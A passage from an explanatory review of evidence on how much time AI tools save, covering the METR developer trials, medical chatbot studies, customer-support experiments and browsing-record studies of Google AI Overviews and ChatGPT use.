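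The developers' expertise probably explains much of the slowdown, which was greater on the tasks they knew best. They had years of unwritten knowledge about their projects that the AI lacked. Becker and colleagues say that AI could well speed up programmers who are working with unfamiliar code or starting a small project. The programmers in Peng and colleagues' experiment were starting a small project.

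### Feeling faster

Before starting, the METR developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but AI had increased their time by 19%. Outside experts also wrongly predicted a cut, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could easily be mistaken for working faster, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether developers were trading speed for ease.

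People can also underestimate how much AI helps. Peng and colleagues asked their programmers to guess how much Copilot had helped, and the average guess was a gain of 35%, well below the measured 56%. Those programmers had done the task only once, so they had nothing to compare it with. But the METR developers had done many tasks both with and without AI, and they still thought it had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Together, the two results suggest that personal impressions are unreliable, but they don't establish how much to discount them.

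### When people refuse to work without AI

During 2025, many programmers started using agents, AI programs that carry out a whole task and edit the files themselves. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the trial's estimates in February 2026 but warned that they were unreliable.

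| | First trial | Second trial, original developers | Second trial, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in task time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Range that fits the data | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both groups in the second trial seem to have saved time with AI, but both ranges include no effect. METR believes the true savings were larger. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and many participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer explained that a task might take two hours with AI and 20 hours without, and that being randomly assigned to do it without AI would be painful.

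A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. Doing all ten with AI would take 14.6 hours instead of 20, a saving of 27%. But if the developer keeps the four best AI tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%. Even with perfect random assignment, that figure is correct only for the tasks in the trial and is a poor estimate of the saving across the developer's job.

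The experiment had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay by two thirds, which gave developers less reason to work without AI.

The first trial partly shared this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes leaving out tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large, open-ended tasks that were awkward to define. The 19% slowdown may therefore be too pessimistic an estimate for these developers' work as a whole, even if it is right for the tasks they submitted.

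Selection is unlikely to be hiding a very large gain among the people who took part in the second trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, estimates an overall speed-up of 6%, with estimates ranging from 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers. Under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect, the speed-up was about 20%. The reanalysis can do little to correct for the absence of the keenest AI users, who never joined the trial.

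METR is considering running shorter experiments with higher pay, or returning to giving everyone the same task. It could also assign each person to use AI for all of their tasks or none, which would stop people from holding back particular tasks. But some people would then have to give up AI completely, so even more would probably refuse to take part.

Methods that don't require anyone to give up AI produce much higher estimates of the gain. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent, and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On this measure the staff worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast, but the researcher who did the analysis calls this a soft upper bound and thinks the true gain is substantially lower. In an early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median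 respondent felt three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). METR's own staff, who know the results of the first trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group.

### Do newer models save more time?

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, kept the tasks the same and varied the model to test whether newer models save more time. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with one of 13 language models or without AI. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. One was to correct a report on whether a textile company should open a factory in Greece, and another was to work out whether a new checkout page led more visitors to buy. Merali does not say whether the people without AI could search the web, but most tasks came with the figures or documents needed, so search would have made little difference.

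Task time fell by about 8% for each additional year of model progress, measured by release date. The fall was about 11% a year on analytical and writing tasks and about 5% on tasks that also required other software, such as drawing up a project timetable in a spreadsheet. The 5% fall could be due to chance.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. Merali's calculation treats people without AI as if they had a model released in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. The trend therefore mixes the difference between newer and older models with the difference between AI and no AI, so it could slope downward even if all 13 models were equally good. When Merali looked at AI users alone, a tenfold increase in the computing used to train their model was associated with about 6% less time, but this could easily be chance.

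The plain comparison between AI and no AI is also inconclusive on time. After adjustment for the type of task, people with AI took about two and a half minutes less than the group without it, which averaged 27 minutes, but chance could account for this difference too. Yet Merali reports that AI raised base earnings per minute by 81%. Both figures can be correct because everyone earned the same $15 for an acceptable piece of work, so a few very quick workers can pull up the average pay per minute. If one person takes 10 minutes and another takes 50, their average time is 30 minutes, the same as for two people who each take 30. But the first pair earns an average of $0.90 a minute, 80% more than the second pair's $0.50.

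The 81% also depends on baseline earnings of $0.69 a minute, an estimate from Merali's statistical model. The people without AI actually averaged $0.98 a minute, and a simple comparison with that figure gives a 50% gain from AI.

The results on quality are clearer. AI raised the average grade by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. Merali also had graders mark work that the models produced alone. On the analytical tasks, the best models scored above 6, while people working alone scored about 3.5. People who worked with a model scored about 4.3 whether it was weak or strong, improving the weak models' work but making the strong models' work worse.

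This fits Noy and Zhang's 2023 finding that editing ChatGPT's text did not raise its grade, and it means that a better model will not necessarily lead to better finished work. The result may not hold for the way people use AI now, though, because Merali's participants had a text-only chat window, while many current tools can open the spreadsheet and make the timetable.

### Trials inside companies

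Field trials measure what people produce in their ordinary work, as in the study of customer-support staff by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. The largest one in programming, by Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues (2025), combined three randomised experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, with nearly 5,000 developers in all. According to Imas's summary, it found that using an AI coding tool raised the number of completed *pull requests* (batches of changes that programmers submit for others to review) by 26%. If the hours worked and the size of each batch stayed the same, each pull request took about 21% less time.

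Becker and colleagues point out that programmers with AI may split the same work into smaller batches or write longer code that does the same thing, and either would raise measured output without any more getting done. In the companies' data, developers with the tool made 38% more *builds*, which are attempts to turn code into a working program, but the share of builds that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points. Some of the extra activity was probably trial and error. The 26% result is still much more relevant to a company than the 56% from the web-server task, because it comes from the developers' real jobs.

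Outside programming, some experiments compare working with an AI to working with another person. Imas describes an experiment by Harang Ju and Sinan Aral (2025) in which 2,310 people edited advertisements with either a human partner or an AI. Those with the AI produced about 73% more advertising text per worker, but pairs of people did better on images. The researchers then ran the advertisements and counted how many viewers clicked on them, which gave some check on the quality of the extra output. At the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, Dell'Acqua and another group of colleagues (2025) had 776 employees develop product ideas alone or in teams. AI improved the ideas of both individuals and teams, but better ideas in a trial may not lead to better products in shops.

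In a trial in Kenya that measured business results, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 small-business owners an assistant built on GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp, and gave the rest a standard business guide. After five months there was no clear average effect on revenue or profit. The assistant seems to have helped businesses that had been doing well and hurt those that had been doing badly, so its advice probably did change what owners did. If the trial had instead measured how quickly owners could draft a business plan, it might have reported a large benefit.

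### Chosen tasks, short trials and no follow-up

Any average time saving depends on which tasks go into it, and access to AI changes which tasks people do. METR (2026) illustrates this with a programmer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, the programmer writes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request and does nothing for documents, so the programmer writes four documents and eight pull requests in the same eight hours. The gain in output per hour has three possible values:

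- The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%.
- The new day's work would once have taken twelve hours and now takes eight, a gain of 50%.
- The gain in value lies somewhere in between and depends on how useful the extra pull requests are. With a formula that METR uses for illustration, in which value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it is 41%.

The three values diverge as AI gets better at one kind of task. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, they become 67%, 200% and 124%. In the extreme case, someone uses AI to build an attractive interactive display of their data that would have taken a week by hand and that nobody much needed, which saves a lot of time but adds almost no value. METR calls this a "Cadillac task". Such tasks would help explain why the median respondent in METR's survey reported working three times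 as fast but said the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

Experiments with a fixed task, such as those by Peng and colleagues and by Noy and Zhang, avoid this problem, but they can't show how much of a worker's week the task takes up. They also pay people in an unusual way. Noy and Zhang's participants benefited from finishing quickly because they could then collect their money and leave. Noy and Zhang acknowledge that an office worker hoping for promotion may do better by being seen to work hard.

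Short trials can also miss what AI does to people's skills. In an experiment that Imas summarises, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2025) had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code). Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, though that difference could be due to chance. On a quiz afterwards they scored 50%, compared with 67% for those without AI, and they did worst on finding errors in code. An engineer who has to fix the program later may lose far more time than the AI saved.

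Finally, time saved by one worker can create work for another. The METR developers submitted their code to their projects' usual reviewers, and the measured times include making the changes those reviewers requested, which is more than most trials include. But they exclude the reviewers' own hours. In Merali's experiment and in Noy and Zhang's, the work was graded but no client acted on it, so a plausible mistake had no consequence beyond a lower grade.

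A Swedish trial of AI for reading mammograms, a different technology from chatbots, checked more thoroughly whether saving time lowered quality. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI, which cut doctors' readings by 44%. The researchers then counted the cancers that came to light between screenings, where missed cases would appear, and found 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. It took years of follow-up on real patients to establish that doctors had saved time without missing more cancers.

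## How the user's skill changes the gain

Studies disagree about who gains most from a chatbot. In some, beginners gain a lot and experts hardly anything, while in others only the people who were already doing well gain. This is partly because "skill" covers several things. *Knowing the subject* means being able to do some or all of the task without help. *Stating the problem fully* means telling the chatbot everything that affects the answer. *Judging the answer* means recognizing both when it is wrong and when it is right.

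Knowing the subject makes it easier to give a chatbot the right information and judge its answers, but it also leaves less for the chatbot to add. AI tools slowed the developers in the METR study most on the tasks they knew best. Someone with no medical training could gain much more from a chatbot's medical knowledge, but may not know which symptoms to mention or which suggestions to take seriously.

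### Chatbots that knew the answer, and people who didn't get it

Between August and October 2024, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in a short written scenario. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient should consider. Participants chose an action and named the conditions behind their choice. Naming any condition on the second group's list counted as a success.

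The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots or to a comparison group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the comparison group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's, while some relied on what they already knew. The study therefore mostly compared chatbots with web search.

Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots, with no person in between.

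| Chatbot | Alone: named a relevant condition | Alone: chose the right action | With a participant: mentioned a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

When tested alone, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The comparison group, who used their own sources, had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the comparison group did. Chatbot users chose the right action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, with no clear difference between them and the comparison group.

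The scoring may slightly exaggerate the gap between the chatbots and their users, because wrong guesses aren't penalized and a chatbot that lists several conditions has more chances to name a correct one than a person who names one or two. But this can't explain why people using search engines did better than people using chatbots, since the researchers scored both groups the same way.

### Where the information went missing

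The right answer was lost at two points. Relevant conditions came up in only about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when the chatbots were given the whole scenario. Fewer than 34.5% of participants then named a relevant condition in their answer, so about half of those who had seen one left it out.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the chatbot needed. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked, and the other nine never did. Some people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invited a narrow reply.

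Small differences in wording could also matter a great deal. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar messages, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In their summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues give the example of whether someone said a headache had come on "suddenly". A doctor would ask about that, but a patient has no particular reason to think the word is important.

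Wording also mattered in the car-buying experiment, but in medicine the doctor normally makes sure the problem is stated properly. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's first message and a fully described case the "preformulation gap". Tests that give a chatbot the complete case leave out the interview in which a doctor would normally close this gap. The paper cites a classic study in which the referral letter and an interview were enough to reach the eventually accepted diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

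Participants who overlooked a correct suggestion made an error of judgement, but the chatbots made judging hard. They suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that participants went on to name, 39% were on it, so they picked out good suggestions only slightly better than chance. Two participants seem to have judged by the chatbot's manner, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another used a good but uncommon method, holding back some information and using it later to test the suggestions.

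When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient, the model named a relevant condition 61% of the time, nearly twice as often as people did. Its instructions were to act as if it had no medical knowledge, but it may still have drawn on medical information from its training. The gap between the model and people suggests that much of the loss came from how people used the chatbots, not just from the chatbots' difficulty with conversation.

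All three models are now old. A newer chatbot could reduce both losses by asking for missing symptoms and listing fewer wrong conditions. Measuring the improvement would require another trial with real people, because neither exam scores nor the artificial patients predicted well which scenarios people would get wrong. The conditions were also common ones that many people would recognise without help, so a chatbot may help more when the illness is rare.

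### A larger trial that has yet to report

A Chinese trial could provide a better comparison with search. According to its registry entry, as copied by the trial-listing site Syfrah (2025), researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan enrolled 6,360 adults between April and July 2025. Each person read one of 48 medical scenarios, named up to three possible causes and chose how urgently to seek care. They then answered again after looking the problem up with either the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine such as Baidu, Google or Bing. The search group was not allowed to use chatbots. The team does not seem to have published results.

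Because everyone answered once without help, the trial could show whether people who start out knowing less gain more, which Bean and colleagues' design could not show so directly. But it won't compare speed fairly, because the researchers excluded people who finished too quickly and set the limit at three minutes for the search group and six for the DeepSeek group. Someone who got a good answer in five minutes would be excluded if they used DeepSeek but not if they used Baidu. The team also registered the trial only in November 2025, four months after it had finished, so the registration is weak evidence that they chose their measures before seeing the data.

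### Knowing enough to recognise the answer

Medical students did far better with a chatbot than Bean and colleagues' participants did. In the trial described in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with a chatbot ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare disease that inflames the blood vessels, 85% of the students with a chatbot ranked the correct diagnosis first, compared with none of those without one.

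This result suggests one way some knowledge of a subject helps. Most of the students didn't know the disease well enough to think of it themselves, but they knew enough medicine to accept it when they saw it. Recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it, and a chatbot is most useful to people who can recognise the answer but couldn't have produced it themselves.

The difference between the two trials can't be attributed to medical knowledge alone. The cases were different, and the students had much more room to improve on the hard ones. Nearly all the students had also used language models before.

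Medical training is not always enough for users to benefit from a chatbot, either. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* reports a small trial in which teams of students handled simulated emergencies. Teams with a chatbot were no faster or more accurate than teams without one. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team with the chatbot chose a wrong answer. Observers saw team members stop talking to each other while they used the chatbot, and often leave the decision to it. The observers suspected that badly written questions were partly to blame, but nobody measured how good the questions were.

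### What helps people judge an answer

A chatbot can still mislead specialists, especially if it cites sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, an assistant that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to them. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer, rated whether its sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

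The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They had no help on their first look at a question and always had CORA on their second, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking again. They could also have gained more from CORA, which the reported figures imply was right about 87.5% of the time on the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the sources.

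The physicians' judgement depended heavily on the citations:

| Situation | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Relying on the sources was mostly sensible, because CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question saw support for its answer, and 66% otherwise. But checking that a citation matches the answer doesn't establish that the answer is right. When a source seemed to back a wrong answer, 15 of 23 physicians gave up a right one. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly vary the citations, so a convincing source may partly be a sign of a difficult question.

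People without medical training can make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health questions. Only 19% of those 63 cross-checked the chatbot's answers, and 48% followed them. Both figures were lower than for information from search engines. Many people who doubt a chatbot's answer seem to disregard it rather than check it, which wastes the time they spent getting it.

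### Do beginners or experts gain more?

The best-known evidence that AI narrows skill gaps comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of 5,179 customer-support agents. The company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. It did this in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had the assistant with agents who didn't have it yet. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour. The gains went mainly to newer and less-skilled agents, and *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that the assistant did not significantly help the most skilled or experienced agents. A likely explanation is that the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, who therefore had little to learn from it.

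*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on similar work at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, an AI assistant suggested to 2,895 support agents what a customer's problem was and how to solve it, while another 3,045 agents worked without it. Both groups had the customer's order history and a searchable library of standard replies. All of the agents had been in the job for less than a year.

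Access to the assistant cut the time agents needed to identify the problem by 7.9%, but that step takes only about 35 seconds of a nearly eight-minute chat. The whole chat got 1.1% shorter. Agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, and Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat would cut identification time by 28% and total time by 4%. Customers gave slightly higher ratings but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

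Agents with low customer ratings before the experiment improved the most. Those in the top fifth got worse: their ratings fell, and more of their customers contacted customer service again. Agents handled two or three chats at once, and when top agents used the assistant, they spent longer in other chats and took longer to reply. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a way of working that had served these agents well, which could happen even if its suggestions weren't bad. Alibaba uses past performance to match agents with customers, so the top agents may also have had somewhat different customers. They were the best of a fairly new group, and agents with ten years' experience might react differently.

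Other experiments had similar results. Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT helped weaker writers most, and Xu and colleagues found that education made less difference to people's results with a chatbot than with a search engine.

There is less evidence that AI widens gaps. The clearest example is the trial in Kenya, where the AI assistant seems to have helped businesses that were doing well and harmed those that were doing badly. Owners had to decide which advice suited their business, whereas a support agent can simply send an answer. The contrast between Bean and colleagues' participants and the medical students also fits, though the two groups were in separate trials.

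One possible explanation for these differing results is that beginners gain when they can use answers unchanged, and experts gain when someone has to judge the answers. The evidence supports the part about beginners well. Alibaba agents could send a suggestion with one click, and many of Noy and Zhang's writers submitted ChatGPT's text without editing it, but Bean and colleagues' participants had to choose among suggestions of mixed quality and did badly.

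Experts don't always gain from chatbots. The METR developers were experts who had AI answers to judge, and they lost time. The consultants who worked on the misleading business case did worse with GPT-4 than without it. Experts gain only if they can spot bad answers in less time than the work would have taken them. The dermatologists had a good chance of gaining because their questions were hard enough that they got 29% wrong on their own, but short enough that they could check the answers quickly.

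### Lessons and practice

A short lesson in using AI may do little if it covers the wrong skill. Some of the consultants got an introduction to writing prompts before the misleading case, but they still did worse than those without AI. The introduction didn't teach them to judge a plausible wrong answer, which was the hard part of the case. The experiment with Chinese vocational students can't show whether telling people to check answers helps, because everyone in it got that instruction.

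Practice doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Over the four weeks at Alibaba, agents sent more and more of the assistant's suggestions unchanged, while the share they edited first stayed about the same. For routine refunds, they may just have learned when the suggestions were good enough. The same habit would be more worrying in work where mistakes are harder to see.

A training trial could separate these skills by giving one group a lesson in describing problems, another a lesson in testing answers, and a third no lesson, and then measuring the errors people missed and the time they took. Bean and colleagues' participants would probably need both lessons, while a dermatologist using CORA needs mainly the lesson in testing answers.

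### What an undetected mistake costs

The user's skill affects how long the chat takes, how long checking takes and how many mistakes get through. A simple formula puts these together:

net saving = search time − (chat time + checking time + chance of an undetected error × time to repair it)

In another invented example from the housing charity, an experienced adviser and a new volunteer each have to tell a tenant how much notice a landlord must give. With a search engine, the adviser would need 12 minutes to find the answer and the volunteer would need 30. With a chatbot, the adviser mentions the type of tenancy and the date it began, gets a usable answer in 4 minutes, and spends another 3 confirming it in the relevant law. The volunteer leaves out the type of tenancy, goes back and forth with the chatbot for 8 minutes, and then spends 5 minutes reading a government page without noticing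 that it covers a different kind of tenancy.

| | Adviser | Volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Search time | 12 min | 30 min |
| Chat time | 4 min | 8 min |
| Checking time | 3 min | 5 min |
| Chance of an undetected error | 1% | 20% |
| Net saving if a mistake takes 10 minutes to repair | 4.9 min | 15 min |
| Net saving if a mistake takes 2 hours to repair | 3.8 min | −7 min |

If the answer is for an internal note that is easy to correct, a mistake takes 10 minutes to fix and the volunteer gains three times as much as the adviser. If it goes into a letter that the tenant acts on, fixing a mistake takes two hours. The adviser still saves nearly 4 minutes, but the volunteer's expected repair time is 0.2 × 120 = 24 minutes, so the volunteer loses time overall. The chatbot narrows the gap between the two people in the first case and widens it in the second, although their skills and the chatbot are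 the same in both. With these numbers, the volunteer is better off using a search engine whenever a mistake would take more than 85 minutes to fix.

A study that timed only the first task would leave out the repair. It would show a saving of 57% for the volunteer (13 minutes instead of 30) and 42% for the adviser, which would make it look as if beginners gain more.

The formula overstates the chatbot's disadvantage because it assumes that people who search make no mistakes. More than half of Bean and colleagues' comparison group failed to name a relevant condition. If the volunteer would have got the notice period wrong 12% of the time with a search engine, the chatbot adds only 8 percentage points of risk. The expected extra repair time is then 9.6 minutes, and the chatbot saves the volunteer 7.4 minutes overall, even on the letter. The comparison should count only the additional mistakes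 that get through with a chatbot, but few studies measure mistakes with both tools.

The volunteer could also ask the adviser to check the chatbot's answer. If the adviser looks at the tenant's details and spends 3 minutes checking it, and the risk of an undetected error falls to 1%, the letter takes 8 + 3 + 1.2 = 12.2 minutes of the charity's time. That is nearly 18 minutes less than the volunteer would have spent searching, and about the same as if the adviser had done the search.

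## What browsing records show about chatbots, search and saved time

Researchers chose the tasks in most of the experiments described so far. Software that records browsing shows what people look up for their own reasons and what they do afterwards. These records give good evidence that AI summaries spare people some website visits and reasonable evidence that chatbots replace some searches after a few months, but much weaker evidence of how much time this saves.

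Some researchers write their own browser extensions, which can record clicks and change what people see. Others use data from Comscore, an American company that measures website audiences and rewards households for letting it track their browsing. Its records begin years before ChatGPT, so researchers can follow the same household before and after someone in it starts using a chatbot. Researchers can't learn from an hour-long laboratory experiment whether people keep using a chatbot, which websites they stop visiting, or what they do with the time they save.

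The browsing records in the studies below come from computers, so they miss questions people ask ChatGPT on their phones. They also leave out what people do offline, and rarely show whether people got what they needed. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a leaking tap. Learning how to fix it might take half an hour with plumbing forums and videos, or two minutes with ChatGPT. Browsing records could show the difference in time, but not whether the repair worked.

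### Hiding Google's AI summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured the effect of AI summaries by hiding them from some users. For two weeks in January and February 2026, they recorded the browsing of 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. A browser extension hid Google's AI Overviews from 374 participants, chosen at random, and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The extension sent every search by the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like form of search.

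Google produced an overview for about 42% of queries.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to websites per search, when Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click, when Google produced an overview | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks to websites per search, when it did not | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches per person in two weeks | 98 | 93 |
| Ease of finding information, out of 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

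The overviews cut clicks by 38% on the searches where they appeared. Agarwal and Sen reported a 39.8% reduction in a later summary of their revised results. These figures exclude clicks on advertisements, which did not change. The small differences in the third and fourth rows could be due to chance. Since the two groups behaved alike when there was no overview to hide, the overviews almost certainly caused the drop in clicks.

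Only overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them, affected clicks. Position may not be the reason, though, because Google may place overviews further down for different kinds of query.

Some earlier studies compared website traffic before and after Google introduced its overviews. Others compared searches with and without a summary. *UCLA Anderson Review's Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes one of these, by the Pew Research Center, which tracked almost 70,000 Google searches in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of those without. That comparison could mislead because Google doesn't choose at random which queries get a summary. But in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people whose overviews were hidden clicked nearly as often for queries that would have had one (0.61) as for other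 queries (0.66), so the choice of queries may not distort such comparisons much.

### Fewer clicks, but how many minutes?

Fewer clicks don't necessarily save time, because people also have to read the overview. Agarwal and Sen's plan for the experiment, registered beforehand as *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), lists time on the search page as one of the main outcomes. Their April draft does not report it, and neither do published accounts of the June revision, so the experiment doesn't yet show whether overviews make searching faster.

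A rough calculation suggests that any saving was small. Over the two weeks, people whose overviews were hidden made about 7.6 more website visits on queries that would otherwise have had an overview. If each visit took two minutes, which is a guess, the overviews saved the other group about 15 minutes per person. But people in that group also saw around 41 overviews each, and reading each one for 20 seconds would use up nearly all of that time. The real saving could be larger, since people without an overview spend longer scanning the links.

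The visits that people skipped seem to have been ordinary. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the revised paper reports that the two groups spent similar amounts of time on the websites they opened and were equally likely to leave within ten seconds. If the overviews had mainly replaced quick, useless visits, the group that saw overviews would have stayed longer on the websites it did open.

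Users rated their searches no better with overviews than without, and more than 95% of both groups either noticed no change to Google or weren't sure. This is good evidence against a large benefit but weaker evidence against a small one, because people gave their ratings at the end of the two weeks. Agarwal said in an interview with Seufert, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that someone might find each search slightly more convenient and not remember it two weeks later. The experiment also doesn't show whether people who stopped at the overview had the right answer.

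The results for AI Mode are only exploratory, because many people left that group. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed a different one to get around it. Those who stayed clicked through to websites 0.36 times per search and rated their overall satisfaction at 2.9 out of 5. People using Google as usual clicked through 0.52 times per search and rated their satisfaction at about 4. The people who disliked AI Mode most had probably left, so its average rating might otherwise have been lower. But the participants had to use AI Mode for every search, even when they only wanted to reach a website they already knew. People who choose a chatbot for questions that suit it may be much happier with it.

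### Households that took up ChatGPT

Blank and colleagues studied how people spend their time at home after they start using ChatGPT. They had Comscore browsing records from more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024, and used 42,886 of these households for their main estimates. By the end of 2024, about 16% of households had used ChatGPT on a home computer.

The researchers used a language model to sort 160,000 websites by purpose. "Productive" sites are for unpaid tasks such as studying, shopping and looking for a job, while "leisure" sites include Facebook and sports news. The sorting is crude because it counts all time on Google as productive, even when people are searching for fun, and Google accounts for a quarter of all productive time.

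Simply comparing households that use ChatGPT with those that don't would be misleading. Someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also spend more time online, without one causing the other. Blank and colleagues therefore used an *instrument*, something that makes people more likely to adopt ChatGPT but should not otherwise affect their later browsing. Their instrument was what households did online in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

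Suppose two households have the same income and age and live in the same city, but in 2021 one spent more time on sites that ChatGPT can mostly replace, such as Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet. That household had more reason to take up ChatGPT later. If its leisure browsing then grew faster than the other's, and its 2021 habits could have affected that growth only through ChatGPT, then ChatGPT must have caused the difference.

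Households one standard deviation higher on this measure were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, their leisure browsing grew by about 4% more than other households', while their productive browsing, including time on ChatGPT, grew no faster. The method attributes the whole 4% to the extra 2.5% of households that adopted ChatGPT, so their leisure browsing would have to be about 4.5 times what it would otherwise have been.

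An increase that large is hard to believe, because it would mean that a household that used to spend an hour an evening on leisure sites now spends four and a half hours. The estimate is also very uncertain, since the data would fit anything from 10% more leisure browsing to about 18 times as much. The finding that productive time stayed flat is just as uncertain. It could have fallen by more than half or more than doubled.

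The method also magnifies small errors. If leisure browsing grew by 1% more in the more exposed households for an unrelated reason, the result would be an apparent ChatGPT effect of about 50%. For example, a household that used study sites heavily in 2021 may have had teenagers taking classes from home, who by 2024 had more time for games. Blank and colleagues adjusted for the general kinds of website each household visited, which should reduce this problem. They also found no difference in trends before ChatGPT's release, and the growth in leisure browsing came mainly in 2024, when more people were using ChatGPT. These checks make it more likely that ChatGPT had some effect, but they don't make its estimated size credible.

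### How flat browsing time becomes a gain of 76% to 176%

Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made productive tasks at home 76% to 176% more efficient. They inferred this gain from browsing records, in which total browsing rose but productive browsing did not rise with it. Productive browsing didn't fall either, so the records don't show time moving from chores to leisure.

Blank and colleagues used rainy weather, which keeps people indoors and online, to estimate how much productive browsing should have risen. When rain raises total browsing by 10%, productive browsing rises by about 9% and leisure browsing by about 14%. If that pattern held, a 4.5-fold increase in leisure browsing would come with a 2.8-fold increase in productive browsing. The actual increase was about 1%, so productive browsing was lower than expected by a factor of about 2.76. They interpret this as a sign that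 people were getting the same tasks done in less time, and the factor of 2.76 gives the 176% figure. The 76% figure assumes that ChatGPT also made leisure browsing more efficient, by half as much.

However, neither percentage is the efficiency gain itself. When a task gets quicker, people tend to do more of it, so the time they spend on it falls by less than efficiency rises. In the model,

factor by which time falls short = (factor by which efficiency rises)^(1 − *η*)

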